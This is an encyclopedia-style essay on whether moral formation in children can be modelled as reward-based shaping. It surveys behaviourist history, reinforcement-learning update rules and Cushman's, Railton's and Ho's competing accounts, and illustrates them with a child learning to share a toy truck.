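# Moral formation as reward-based shaping of conduct

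## What the question asks

Moral formation is the cultivation of a person's moral intentions, feelings, habits and perception. Parents do most of it and schools do some. Philosophers have argued about how it works since Plato. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists proposed the reward account, in which children become good by learning which acts are rewarded. Adults approve of some acts and correct others, the child repeats the approved acts and drops the corrected ones, and over the years this forms the child's character. In the main rival accounts, which centre on virtue or love, approval and correction explain only part of how anyone becomes good.

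A four-year-old girl is playing with a truck at nursery. When she gives a boy a turn, her teacher smiles and tells her that was kind. When she grabs the truck back, the teacher frowns, says no, and returns it to the boy. Her parents do much the same at home. This goes on from September, and by spring the girl shares.

Her conduct, meaning what she observably does, has changed, and an observer could count how often she takes turns with the truck. Other things may have changed that a count would not show. She may share because she wants the smile, because she fears the frown, or because the boy wants a go. She may hand the truck over gladly or with a pang, and she may or may not feel bad about a grab that nobody saw. She may have learned only that this room has a rule, or she may understand what is wrong with grabbing and be able to explain it to her little brother. In September she saw the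 boy as an obstacle near the truck, and by spring she may see him as someone who has been waiting. Psychologists have long looked for more than conduct here. Internalisation is the process by which a standard first upheld by others comes to guide a person without their supervision. The encyclopedia article *Moral Development* counts remorse after a transgression, and the ability to judge by a standard and justify it to others, as parts of this process.

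### Formation, feedback and shaping

In *Making Children Moral*, the philosopher of education Michael Hand distinguishes moral formation from moral inquiry, the rational investigation of what morality requires and why. A class debating whether sharing is always fair is doing inquiry, while the teacher with the truck is doing formation. Hand's definition of formation covers intentions, feelings and habits. Perception should be included too, because on some of the rival accounts most of the change is in how the girl sees the boy.

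Smiles and frowns like the teacher's are evaluative feedback, meaning reward, punishment, praise or blame that one person gives to change what another does in future. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) defines such feedback by four conditions: a social agent causes an experience, the experience is rewarding or aversive, another social agent has it, and the purpose is to make that other agent learn. If the truck's tailgate pinches the girl's finger, she may learn from the pinch, but nobody gave her feedback. The boy's tears may teach her more than the frown does, but they count as evaluative feedback only if he is crying in order to stop her.

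"Shaping" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the laboratory, it means rewarding successive approximations to an act that the animal does not yet perform. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces shaping by hand to 1943, when B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article on animal training. To teach a dog to hold its head high, the article explains, the trainer sights a line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head happens to rise above the line, and then moves the line up. A magazine writer who doubted the method brought Skinner a Dalmatian, and within twenty minutes the dog was running up a wall.

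A nursery teacher could work that way. She could praise the girl for letting the boy touch the truck, then only for letting go of it, and finally only for giving him a full turn. Most teachers instead wait for something like sharing and then praise it. Shaping in the loose sense, which is the one that matters for moral formation, covers both. It means changing conduct step by step through rewards and punishments that depend on what the learner does. The laboratory successes do not automatically carry over to shaping in this loose sense. Skinner had a hungry dog, cubes of beef, and a signal he could give at the instant of the jump. The breed also helped, as Peterson points out, because Dalmatians jump anyway.

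### Three claims

The claim that moral formation "can be modelled as" reward-based shaping may mean any of three things. Each needs different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the next.

The *reproduction claim* is that a learner driven by reward could come to behave as a good person behaves. On its own, this is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. If a learner is rewarded for following a consistent rule of conduct and for nothing else, following that rule becomes the best policy, but all the moral content is then in the reward scheme. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), which examines what reward signals could mean in ethical terms, makes the related point that a learner whose rewards represent its self-interest needs a distinct reward function before it can address the moral domain at all. The claim becomes interesting once the rewards have to be ones that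 parents and teachers could actually give, and the learner is also tested in situations outside its training. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) propose such tests for artificial agents. They think a virtue is marked by its persistence when incentives, partners or contexts change, so they would swap the partner or reverse the incentive and see whether the disposition survives. For the girl, that would mean a new boy whom she does not like, or a week in which grabbing works. They also doubt that one number can represent several moral considerations without hiding the trade-offs between them, and they leave open whether reward learning can avoid reducing them in this way.

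The *mechanism claim* says that children do in fact acquire good conduct by reward learning. A reward learner that imitated the girl perfectly would not establish this, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. The relevant evidence is whether changes in children's conduct follow the feedback they receive, whether the conduct fades when feedback stops, and whether children learn moral things that nobody rewarded. The psychologist Hans Eysenck (1980), in *The Development of Morality in Adolescence*, gave the claim an unusually blunt form. In his theory, Pavlovian conditioning produces conscience. The misdeed is the conditioned stimulus, the scolding or smack is the unconditioned stimulus, and pain, fear or anxiety is the response. After thousands of pairings, the misdeed alone brings on the anxiety. Words such as "naughty" and "wicked" group many different misdeeds together,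 so the anxiety spreads across the group, and a child with a strong enough conscience then punishes herself when no adult is there to do it.

Eysenck predicted from this that permissive schools would have worse-behaved pupils, and he cited a 1979 study by Michael Rutter and colleagues that found such a pattern. The finding only weakly supports conditioning in particular, because any theory in which correction teaches children something would predict it, including theories in which the child listens to the reason for the correction and thinks about it.

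The strongest claim, the *identity claim*, is that being morally well formed is nothing more than having the dispositions that reward produces. This does not follow from the mechanism claim. A child may learn to read because her grandfather gives her a biscuit for every page. The biscuits explain how she learned to read but very little about what reading is.

Observation of children alone cannot settle the identity claim, because the claim concerns what counts as being good. Settling it also takes argument, usually from cases. In one familiar case, a girl shares but hates doing it, and a critic says she is less well formed than a girl who shares gladly. The case refutes the view that good character is the same as good conduct, but a defender of reward need not hold that view. Behaviourists held that emotions could be conditioned along with actions, so approval might also teach a child to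 be glad to share.

In a more difficult case, two girls both share gladly, one because sharing has become pleasant to her and the other because the boy has been waiting. If they would act differently in some situation, such as when the truck has a sharp edge that would hurt him, the defender can answer that suitable rewards would have trained that difference too. But if they would act and feel the same in every situation, the critic has to explain how they differ. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether reasons and ways of seeing can be fully described as dispositions of the kind that reward produces.

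According to the reward account, moral formation is fundamentally shaping by evaluative feedback. The account therefore depends on at least the mechanism claim, and its strongest version also includes the identity claim.

### A short history of the idea

The idea that upbringing works through pleasure and pain is ancient. In Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian visitor argues that pleasure and pain are a child's first sensations and that goodness and badness first reach the soul through them. He describes education as training these responses before the child can follow a reasoned account. Once the child can reason, her reason agrees with her trained responses, and he calls that agreement as a whole goodness. Aristotle, in the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, cites Plato with approval and adds that punishment is a kind of cure, which works through opposites. Later in the same work he remarks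 that we steer the young "by the rudders of pleasure and pain". Neither held the reward account, because both thought that a good upbringing must also shape pleasure itself, so that a person enjoys and hates the things she ought to.

The modern version dropped that aim but kept the rudders. John Watson proposed in 1919 that, apart from a few innate reflexes, everything a person does results from conditioning. According to *Socialization*, an encyclopedia article by Burton, Whiting and colleagues, his direct influence on the study of social development faded after about a decade, but his insistence on experiment and observable behaviour lasted. A group at Yale then applied learning theory to the upbringing of children. According to Eleanor Maccoby's *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children* (1992), behaviourists saw parents as teachers who set the agenda and handed out the consequences,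 and a child's social life as an accumulating stock of habits. They thought a habit could be unlearned at any age once it no longer brought outside rewards. This left a gap, because every theory of socialisation has to explain why people behave well when nobody is watching.

Anxiety was the usual way of filling this gap, and some researchers had great confidence in punishment. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reported preliminary observations of puppies whose trainers swatted them with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. Left with nothing but horsemeat, the puppies starved. Solomon thought that punishing one act while rewarding an alternative could yield "a highly reliable dog or child". Skinner objected to punishment as a means because he thought it suppresses an act only temporarily and has harmful side effects. He allowed none of it in his fictional utopia,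 *Walden Two*. The puppies illustrate why reliability without supervision falls short of moral formation, since they kept refusing horsemeat after their restraint could no longer serve any purpose.

The best-known attempt to test such ideas on families was a Harvard study of nearly 400 households. *Patterns of Child Rearing* (Sears, Maccoby and Levin, 1957) reported what mothers said about how they raised their children, but the study's larger purpose was to connect parents' methods with independent assessments of the children. Maccoby wrote 35 years later that the team found so few connections that it published almost nothing about them. She added, rightly, that the weak results did not refute the theory. The researchers had combined learning theory with psychoanalysis, so they asked about weaning, toilet training, aggression and dependency. Maccoby observes that if they had followed behaviour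 theory alone, they might have studied how children learn to share toys. The mothers also described what they generally did, rather than what happened after a specific act, such as a child grabbing a toy.

In the 1970s, Gerald Patterson's group recorded family interactions moment by moment in the homes of aggressive and less aggressive boys. Contrary to the group's expectations, the records did not show that the parents of aggressive boys rewarded aggression more often. These parents punished somewhat more, but their punishments worked less well. Yet when therapists helped families establish firm and predictable rules, some of the boys improved. Consequences evidently mattered, but counting rewards and punishments did not explain how.

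Aronfreed is often grouped with the conditioning theorists, and much of *Conduct and Conscience* (1968) concerns anxiety, guilt and the suppression of behaviour. But its chapter on the mechanisms of socialisation treats observational learning, verbal control and empathic experience alongside learning from consequences. By then the simple reward theory was already losing ground. Noam Chomsky had attacked Skinner's account of language in 1959, and students of early speech found that parental reinforcement had little to do with how children acquire grammar. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* objects that textbooks tell this story as though Chomsky simply won, but it grants that Skinner overstated his case. Albert Bandura showed that children pick up new behaviour by watching, without performing it and without any reward. Research on attachment, the bond between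 an infant and a caregiver, counted against the theory more directly. If attention rewards crying, infants whose mothers respond promptly should cry more, but they came to cry less.

Few researchers showed that approval and correction do nothing. The field mostly moved on to other questions, which Ho and colleagues find unsatisfying because people plainly reward and punish one another all the time. The idea has returned through reinforcement learning, a mathematical framework for learning and choosing from reward and punishment. It separates reward, a signal the learner treats as good in itself, from value, the learner's estimate of the reward an action or situation will lead to. The learner can form that estimate in different ways, such as by simple association or by planning with an internal map of causes and effects. A child who thinks ahead, or who learns by watching what happens to others,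 is therefore much less of a problem for the new version than for Watson's. Ho and colleagues doubt that children treat praise as a reward to collect, and argue that it works better as information about which actions are worth doing.

### The rival accounts

Virtue-based accounts say that moral formation aims at virtue, a settled state of character from which a person chooses good acts for their own sake and with fitting feelings. Good conduct is the outward part of virtue. These accounts can give practice, praise and even punishment a large role in the early years, but they deny that a girl's moral formation is complete if she always shares but does so only to earn a smile.

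Love-centred accounts say that moral formation consists in loving rightly, or depends on being loved. Some concern what the child comes to care for, and have a precedent in Plato's Athenian, who wanted education to teach children "to love what ought to be loved". On these accounts the girl makes progress as the boy comes to matter to her. Others concern what the child receives, especially affection that does not depend on her behaviour. The closest theory in psychology is attachment theory. The Yale researchers had treated a small child's clinging as a habit she must drop to become independent, but Maccoby reports that attachment theorists believed the relationship itself makes her independence possible.

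## Learning the value of an action from reward

In the modern reward account, a reinforcement learner meets a series of situations, called states, and in each one she chooses among several actions. After each action she gets some reward (a number, which may be zero or negative) and moves to a new state. She wants as much reward as she can get over time, so she has to learn the value of each action.

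For the girl at nursery, suppose the state is "the boy wants the truck", the action is handing it over, and the teacher's praise is a reward of 1. Write V for the girl's current estimate of what sharing brings, and r for the reward she actually gets. After each act she revises the estimate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what she got and what she expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap she closes each time. With α = 0.2 and V starting at 0, the first praised act produces an error of 1, and V rises to 0.2. The next error is 0.8, so V rises by 0.16. Each praised act raises V by less as she comes to expect praise. Now suppose the teacher stops noticing, and the girl shares five more times without praise.

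| Value of sharing after act number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised acts | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Unpraised acts that follow | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Five unpraised acts remove two-thirds of the value that five praised acts added. The learner also needs a rule for turning values into conduct, and the simplest is to take the action with the highest value. Suppose keeping the truck has a constant value of 0.3 to her. The teacher has to coax her through the first two acts, until the value of sharing exceeds 0.3. When the praise stops, she shares for four more turns, and an observer would see no change. But the value of sharing has by then fallen to 0.28, so she keeps the truck on the next turn. With a lower learning rate, she would both learn and unlearn the lesson more slowly. At α = 0.05, five praised acts raise V only to about 0.23, and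 she would still need coaxing.

In this model, punishment has more lasting effects than reward, because the learner revises an action's value only when she performs it. If frowns have driven the value of grabbing well below zero, she stops grabbing and has no chance to find out that the frowns have ended, so the value stays low. Her good deeds, by contrast, need continued reward. Solomon's puppies, which starved rather than eat the forbidden horsemeat, behaved as such a learner would. The contrast is less stark in real children, who sometimes try a forbidden thing again and see what happens to others who do.

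Sharing can last without praise if something else keeps rewarding it. If the boy's pleasure is worth 0.5 to the girl, V settles at 0.5 after the praise stops, and she keeps sharing. In that case, the praise only got her started, and a defender of the reward account has to explain why his pleasure is worth anything to her. Finding out what children actually do when adults withdraw a reward requires experiments.

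Many rewards also come late. The fuller version of the rule deals with delay by adding in the value of whatever situation the action leads to, reduced by a discount factor γ:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V′ is the value of the best action available in the next state. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. If handing over the truck is worth 1, walking across the room to the boy comes to be worth 0.9, although nobody has ever praised the girl for walking. This improves on older theories of habit, because value can spread back along a chain of acts to ones that no adult noticed. There is evidence that brains do something similar. When monkeys learn that a light predicts juice, their dopamine neurons stop responding to the juice and start responding to the light. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of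 Norm Compliance*, credit the discovery of such signs of learning in dopamine circuits with two decades of rapid progress in the study of decisions.

### Two ways to reach a value

A learner who uses only these updates is called model-free. She stores a number for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest number. The number summarizes her past experience with the action, but she has no record of why the action was good or what it leads to. A model-based learner keeps a model of causes and effects. She predicts what each action would lead to, adds up the rewards along the way, and chooses the action with the best total. This takes far more computing because the possible futures multiply at every step, but she can change her choice as soon as she learns something new.

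Psychologists distinguish model-based from model-free learning by making a reward worthless. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more, and put it back by the lever. A model-based rat would leave the lever alone. Under some conditions rats do, but under others they keep pressing for food they do not want. In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) describes flipping the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs while on his way down to replace the dead bulb. He knows the light will not come on, but years of success have given the action a value of its own, and he flips the switch before his knowledge about the bulb affects what he does.

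Foresight makes conduct more considerate only if the learner already counts what happens to the boy as part of the reward. If the truck has a broken, sharp edge, a model-free girl hands it to him anyway, because handing it over has always gone well. A model-based girl who cares whether he gets hurt foresees the cut finger and keeps the truck. A model-based girl who wants only the teacher's smile keeps it as soon as she notices that the teacher has left the room, while the model-free girl goes on sharing for a few more turns out of habit.

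### Recoiling from an act that does no harm

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman used the two kinds of learning to explain why people judge two similar cases differently. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people say it is right to pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, although this would also kill one and save five. Earlier theories attributed the difference to emotion overriding reason. Cushman objected that both responses need feeling as well as information, since knowing that five is more than one does not by itself move anyone to act. In his account, a model-based process compares the outcomes and favours intervening in both cases. A model-free process attaches value to the act itself, based on its past results. Violent shoving has a strongly negative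 value because, since early childhood, it has led to tears, scolding and retaliation. Pulling levers has no such history, so the model-free process does not oppose intervening in that case.

Cushman extended the idea from bodily movements to the steps of a plan. A person who pushes the man has to adopt "harm this man" as a step towards stopping the trolley, and plans that include such a step have usually turned out badly. A person who diverts the trolley needs only the step "divert the trolley", and the death is a side effect. Cushman also used the theory to explain why people judge it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Model-free values attach mainly to particular actions, and much less to doing nothing, which is always an option. This fits the results of an experiment on how people learn a group's norms. *Learning how to behave* (2021) reports that participants learned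 active behaviours faster than omissions, and that they adapted to changed norms in every case except that of active harm.

This extension makes the theory harder to test. If an action can be anything from an arm movement to an abstract step in a plan, a theorist who knows how people judge a case can usually describe the act in a way that fits the theory. The theory therefore needs evidence from outside the trolley dilemmas, and the best-known evidence comes from an experiment with fake weapons.

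Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), asked whether people recoil from a harmful-looking act when they know that it will harm nobody. They divided 108 adults among three conditions. In the first, participants performed five pretend attacks. They hit a man's fake shin (a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg) with a hammer and his rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. In the second condition, participants watched someone else do these things. In the third, they made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as hammering an imaginary nail, cutting a cardboard loaf, and knocking the dust out of a hand broom. Before each act, the experimenter explained that it was pretend and gave the participant a minute to think about it.

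The researchers used blood pressure and the heart's output to calculate how strongly the blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance rises when small vessels tighten, a response associated with stress and threat. In readings taken before the acts, it rose by an average of 75 units among people about to perform an attack, 34 among those about to watch one, and 29 among those about to do something harmless. At the first reading, before anyone had performed or watched an act, the rises were about 90, 31 and 30.

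If participants were upset because they imagined a victim in pain, watching should have upset them as much as doing. Performers responded more strongly, which suggests that the act itself had a bad value for them, as it would for a model-free learner. But equipment failures, errors and implausible readings removed 33 people from the physiological analysis, and one more refused to perform any of the acts. On a questionnaire, performers and watchers reported feeling equally bad, and worse than the group with harmless tasks. Performers, unlike watchers, may also have been reacting to the awkwardness of being told by a stranger to shoot a man in the face, even with a replica.

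Cushman and colleagues also found that participants with stronger vascular responses were less willing to endorse killing one person to save several, with a correlation of −0.32 across 71 people. An earlier study in the same paper found nearly the same correlation when the stress came from counting backwards in sevens. However, performing the pretend attacks did not change participants' average verdict on the dilemmas. The findings link a person's general reactivity to their moral judgements, but do not show that recoiling from an act causes a person to think it wrong.

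Finding an action aversive also differs from judging it wrong. Ayars (2016) raises three concerns about using model-free learning to explain moral judgement, and the first is that people find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong. Plenty of people would hate to clean a blocked drain or put a hand in a jar of worms, but nobody condemns these acts. A negative stored value may explain why someone holds back, but something else has to make the reluctance a moral one. An action can also be judged wrong without being aversive. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing an order for torture involves none of the movements that usually go with a victim's distress, so it may trigger no aversion at all.

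The experiment does not show where the aversion came from, which is the main question for the reward account. The researchers favour the psychologist James Blair's suggestion that another person's distress is unpleasant in itself, and that hitting becomes unpleasant after being paired with it often enough. On that theory the aversion comes from the boy's tears, so it could be entirely model-free and owe very little to the teacher's frown. Few of the participants can have shot anyone, so they must have learned about guns from films, warnings or similar acts. A theory of reward learning needs to account for such indirect learning.

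### Where a norm can act on the learner

People often follow social norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and theorists disagree about whether the reason is punishment, a preference for fairness, or habit. Morris and Cushman place these theories inside a single reinforcement learner and ask which of the learner's variables a norm would have to change. The disagreement then becomes, at least in part, one about which variable changes.

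A norm could change what an action leads to. At nursery, grabbing brings a frown, and a girl shares because she expects that frown. A norm could instead change what counts as a reward, so that fair turns please her or unfair ones bother her whatever anyone else does. It could also work through stored values, so that she shares without looking ahead because sharing has been rewarded so often. Finally, any learner has to divide the world into situations and options, and a norm might shape that division so that grabbing never occurs to her.

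All four girls share when the teacher is watching. When the teacher leaves, the girl who foresees frowns stops at once, and the girl with a stored habit stops after a while. The girl who takes pleasure in fair turns keeps sharing. The girl who never thinks of grabbing also keeps sharing, until another child shows her how to grab. On this account, internalisation is a move from foreseeing frowns to any of the other three arrangements. It need not be a single process, and two children who a teacher would say have "taken the rule to heart" may behave differently on a bad day.

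Researchers have tried to detect habit by hurrying people. Someone with ten seconds to decide has little time to plan and should fall back on stored values, and in several experiments hurried participants did cooperate more in games with money. Morris and Cushman caution that to show that haste increases obedience to a norm, an experiment should also vary whether the norm is present, which few experiments do. One study tried to instil a norm of competition and found that haste still made people more cooperative. But participants with the competitive norm gave only about one cent less, out of forty, than those with a cooperative one, so they had probably not adopted the new norm. Hurried people are also more willing to retaliate against bad treatment, which suggests that haste increases adherence to norms in general and not just kindness. The results for simple generosity are mixed.

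The framework's breadth is useful for comparing theories, but it makes the reward account harder to test. If a girl shares because it is fair, a theorist can write fairness into her reward function and call her a reward learner. This supports the reproduction claim, but the mechanism claim needs more support because the update rule takes r as given. The rule describes how the girl learns what brings reward, but not how taking fair turns became rewarding to her when she had wanted only the truck in September.

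### More than two systems

The philosopher Julia Haas accepts that moral judgement depends on learned value but thinks Cushman's picture of the mind is too simple. People's moral judgements take account of consequences, whether harm is personal, and other such factors, which the philosopher Joshua May treats as a sign that they reason from moral rules. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition*, Haas (2019) replies that general-purpose valuation, which people also use for non-moral choices, can explain the same evidence. A later version of Cushman's theory bases moral cognition on the habitual, model-free system together with rules learned from other people. Haas argues for three or more decision systems and thinks their interactions explain both how moral judgement ordinarily succeeds and how it predictably fails.

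The usual third candidate is a Pavlovian system, which produces built-in responses such as approaching, freezing or drawing back when something signals good or bad events. These responses do not depend on their past consequences. A pigeon will keep pecking at a lit key that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. Similarly, a child may back away from a sobbing classmate because the sobbing drives her off, even though adults have always praised her for comforting people and she expects that a hug would help. A parent would be wrong to blame her retreat on selfishness or too little praise.

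Shaping, by definition, uses rewards and punishments that depend on what the learner does, whereas Pavlovian learning depends on which events occur together, regardless of what she does. Eysenck's theory of conscience was already Pavlovian, since it held that a misdeed becomes frightening by being paired with scolding. A defender of the reward account can widen it to cover both kinds of learning, and most would. The single number V then no longer describes what a child has learned, and the same smile or smack may affect her planning, habits and reflexes in different ways.

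Reward may also help determine which of several systems guides conduct. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023), in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, describe a learner that uses reward to set how much it relies on moral rules and how much on weighing costs and benefits. A large online experiment on how people learn to make moral decisions confirmed the model's predictions. On this view, a child could learn from experience that rules serve her well in some situations and weighing costs and benefits does in others. This lesson is more sophisticated than "sharing is good", but she could still learn it from reward. She would already need to have the rules and some idea of what counts as a cost.

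### Learning from surprise

Railton disagrees more deeply with the reward account. He agrees that people learn from prediction errors, but in his view the errors that matter most for morality are about how the world works and what other people want, feel and intend. The girl expects the boy to wander off if she keeps the truck, but he stays and cries. She has lost nothing and nobody has scolded her, yet she corrects her picture of him because it was wrong. Over thousands of such corrections she builds a model of other people, and Railton argues that a good model already has some features of a moral point of view. It cannot be centred on her, because the boy's behaviour is easier to predict from his wishes than from hers. It has to be general and treat like cases alike. It even gives her a reason to notice unfairness that benefits her, since an adult who favours her now may later favour someone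 else.

His first evidence that such learning needs no outside reward comes from rats. While a rat rests, the cells that map its maze become active again in sequence, and some sequences trace routes and short cuts it has never taken. Children between 12 and 16 months old try to work out why someone is upset, and they help without reward or encouragement. From about the age of six, a few children in meat-eating families become vegetarians, and they mention the suffering of animals more often than children brought up as vegetarians do. These children are the most telling example for moral formation, because their families had routinely approved of eating meat. A reward theorist could suggest that they were influenced by approval from a friend or a film, but would need evidence of it.

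Someone can have an accurate model of other people without being concerned for them, as a swindler does. Railton explains the concern by empathy. When the girl imagines how the boy feels, the imagined feeling moves her, and on Railton's reading of the evidence it usually moves her to help him, not just to end her own discomfort. A reward theorist can restate this by saying that the boy's relief is rewarding to her. The two sides would then agree that she acts on what she values, but disagree about whether approval had to teach her to value it.

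Railton finds Cushman's explanation of the trolley cases compelling, and he accepts that model-free values exist, since he still reaches for the cellar light switch when the bulb is out. But he doubts that they explain the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge. Habits fade when they stop being rewarded, and he would stop reaching for the switch after a few weeks without a working bulb. Yet pushing the man still seems wrong to philosophers who have thought about the case for decades. This objection is weaker than it looks, because those philosophers have not pushed anyone and seen good results, and model-free learning does not revise the value of an act the learner never performs. Cushman does allow that people can learn from imagined outcomes, but occasionally imagining an unlikely rescue would have to outweigh a lifetime of evidence that shoving people hurts them.

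Railton's new cases give him a better argument. In Beckon, a friendly gesture draws a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. In Wave, a similar gesture sends five workers to safety, but a sixth man also responds and steps into the trolley's path. In Bus, a passenger pushes a large man onto a suicide bomber who is about to board, killing both but saving five people inside. Railton polled his introductory ethics classes, and about 30 to 45 students answered each question.

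| Case | What the person does | Students who said to do it | Students who would trust a friend less for doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | pulls a lever | 85% | 18% |
| Footbridge | pushes a man | 41% | 78% |
| Wave | waves | 87% | 13% |
| Beckon | beckons | 42% | 79% |
| Bus | pushes a man | 70% | 20% |

Beckon and Wave involve almost the same movement but got opposite verdicts. Footbridge and Bus both involve a violent shove, but most students rejected it in Footbridge and accepted it in Bus. A bad value attached to shoving cannot produce this pattern. Cushman's more abstract version explains Beckon better, because harming the man is a step in the plan, but it has trouble with Bus, where the same is true. It also has trouble with a case called Loop, where 90 per cent of the students would pull a lever that sends the trolley into a man whose body stops it.

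Railton thinks that the students were judging what sort of person could do such a thing. Although 41 per cent said that one should push the man off the footbridge, none would trust a friend more for having done it. In Bus, where everyone in the city shares the danger, 41 per cent would trust the friend more. He cites studies in which people who were more willing to push also scored higher on measures of psychopathy. Railton says that his polls are no substitute for controlled experiments. The students saw one another's answers as the course went on, and Bus differs from Footbridge in many ways at once. By the end of one term, 56 per cent of a class would push the man, so the verdict against pushing was less persistent than his argument suggests, even if the unease remained.

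Railton's account also raises a difficulty for the update rule, which works on states and actions that somebody has already labelled. When the teacher says "that was kind", the girl has to work out whether "that" means letting go of the truck, looking at the boy or standing by the window. Railton argues that no one can apply a moral rule without being able to pick out harm, help, intention and accident, and the same goes for learning from praise. He accepts that socialisation by adults can play a part in moral learning, but it builds on a child's understanding of people and cannot supply all of it.

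Kleiman-Weiner (2017) formalizes a similar idea. The learner infers how much weight others give to the welfare of different people, such as family, friends and strangers, from what they do and the judgements they make. She then adjusts her own weights, partly to match the values of others and partly to make her moral views consistent with her own attachments. These weights still resemble values, since the model treats moral choice as a trade-off between people's welfare. But the girl can learn without receiving any reward. She can watch the teacher comfort the boy and infer that his welfare counts, and if the teacher praises her, the praise is further evidence of what the teacher cares about.

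## Approval and correction as messages

When the teacher praises the girl for sharing, the girl may learn that sharing is rewarded, or that the teacher thinks she ought to share. The update rule covers only the lesson about reward, because it treats praise as a quantity to collect, like the monkeys' juice. Ho and colleagues, who see praise as information, illustrated their view in 2017 with two learners who carry on after the praise ends.

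Maria, a toddler, is trying to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, but then has to leave. Maria keeps trying without encouragement and eventually opens it. Allen's mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. Allen does not care for such sentences at first, but he writes them. After he graduates, his mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing clearly because he now finds it satisfying.

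If Maria and Allen had only wanted praise, we would expect them to have given up soon after it stopped, just as an animal stops using a path that no longer leads to honey. Maria seems instead to have taken the smile as a sign that she was making progress. It raised her estimate of the value of trying, since trying led to an open box, which she already wanted. Allen changed more deeply. He came to treat clear writing as good in itself, so his rewards changed, not just his estimate of what would bring them. Ho and colleagues call Maria's kind of learning "value feedback" and Allen's "reward update".

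A father who praises his daughter for sharing may want her to learn that it will bring her friends, whom she already wants, or he may want her to care about sharing for its own sake. The second aim is closer to what most parents want from moral formation. It is also harder to explain, because an animal that could change what it finds rewarding might start to enjoy things that harm it. Ho and colleagues argue that the risk can be worth taking in a social setting. A child who sees healthy adults enjoying avocados may benefit from acquiring the same taste, and other people may trust her more if she enjoys sharing than if she shares for gain. This explains why evolution might have favoured such a capacity, but not how it works in a child. Ho and colleagues cite chilli peppers as evidence that people have this capacity. Many people come to enjoy the burn, but experimenters have found it extremely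 difficult to teach rats to like it.

A learner can also learn more from a message than from a reward. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair to get onto the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny butcher's knife, and his mother scolds him. If he only wants to avoid scolding, he learns to stay off the chair. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he may realize that the chair would have let him reach the knife, and he then has a reason to leave the knife alone even when he can reach it from the floor. Simple association could also spread the bad feeling from the chair to the knife, but it could just as easily spread it to the refrigerator.

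### The maximiser and the interpreter

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) modeled both ways of learning mathematically in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A learner in state s takes an action a, and the teacher responds with feedback f, a number from −1 for the harshest punishment to +1 for the strongest reward. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state.

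The maximiser treats feedback as reward. Her value for an action is the feedback it brings at once plus the most she can expect to collect afterwards:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over π of E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

Here E is the expected total if she follows policy π from then on, and γ is the discount factor. In every state she takes the action with the highest Q. She may estimate Q by habit or by planning, so the model-free girl and the model-based girl who wants smiles are both maximisers.

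The interpreter assumes that the teacher has a target policy, π\*, and tries to work out what it is. She starts with some idea of how likely each policy is and revises it in the light of the history h, meaning everything she has done and the feedback she got:

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

This is Bayes' rule. Each term after the first is the probability that the teacher would have responded as she did if π\* were her target. To find the action most likely to be correct, the interpreter adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each action and takes the action with the highest total.

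In their later experiments, Ho and colleagues made the probability of feedback f proportional to 1/(1 + e⁻²ᶠ) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e²ᶠ) if it was not. Each response therefore multiplies the odds that the action was correct by the ratio of the two, e²ᶠ. Suppose the girl starts with no idea whether her teacher wants her to share the truck or keep it, and the teacher gives mild praise of 0.5 each time she shares. Each time, the odds in favour of sharing grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the probability that sharing is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.73, then to 0.88, and then to 0.95. If the teacher then stops responding, f is 0 and the odds are multiplied by 1, so the probability stays at 0.95 however long the silence lasts, whereas under the update rule the lesson would have faded.

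The interpreter keeps her lesson only because this model treats silence as uninformative. A real child whose teacher has always praised sharing may decide, when the praise stops, that the rule has changed or that the teacher is cross with her. Ho and colleagues also expected in 2017 that an action's value would eventually fade if the learner never discovered what the action was good for.

### Rewards for going round in circles

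The maximiser and the interpreter behave alike when there is one simple thing to learn, such as pressing a particular lever, but they can behave very differently when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog is two steps from the house and its owner, who wants it to go in, gives it a treat worth 1 for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight home is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But the dog can also alternate one step forward and one step back for ever, getting a treat on every other step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. A maximising dog will therefore pace outside the house and never go in. An interpreting dog concludes from the same treats that steps towards the house are correct, and goes home.

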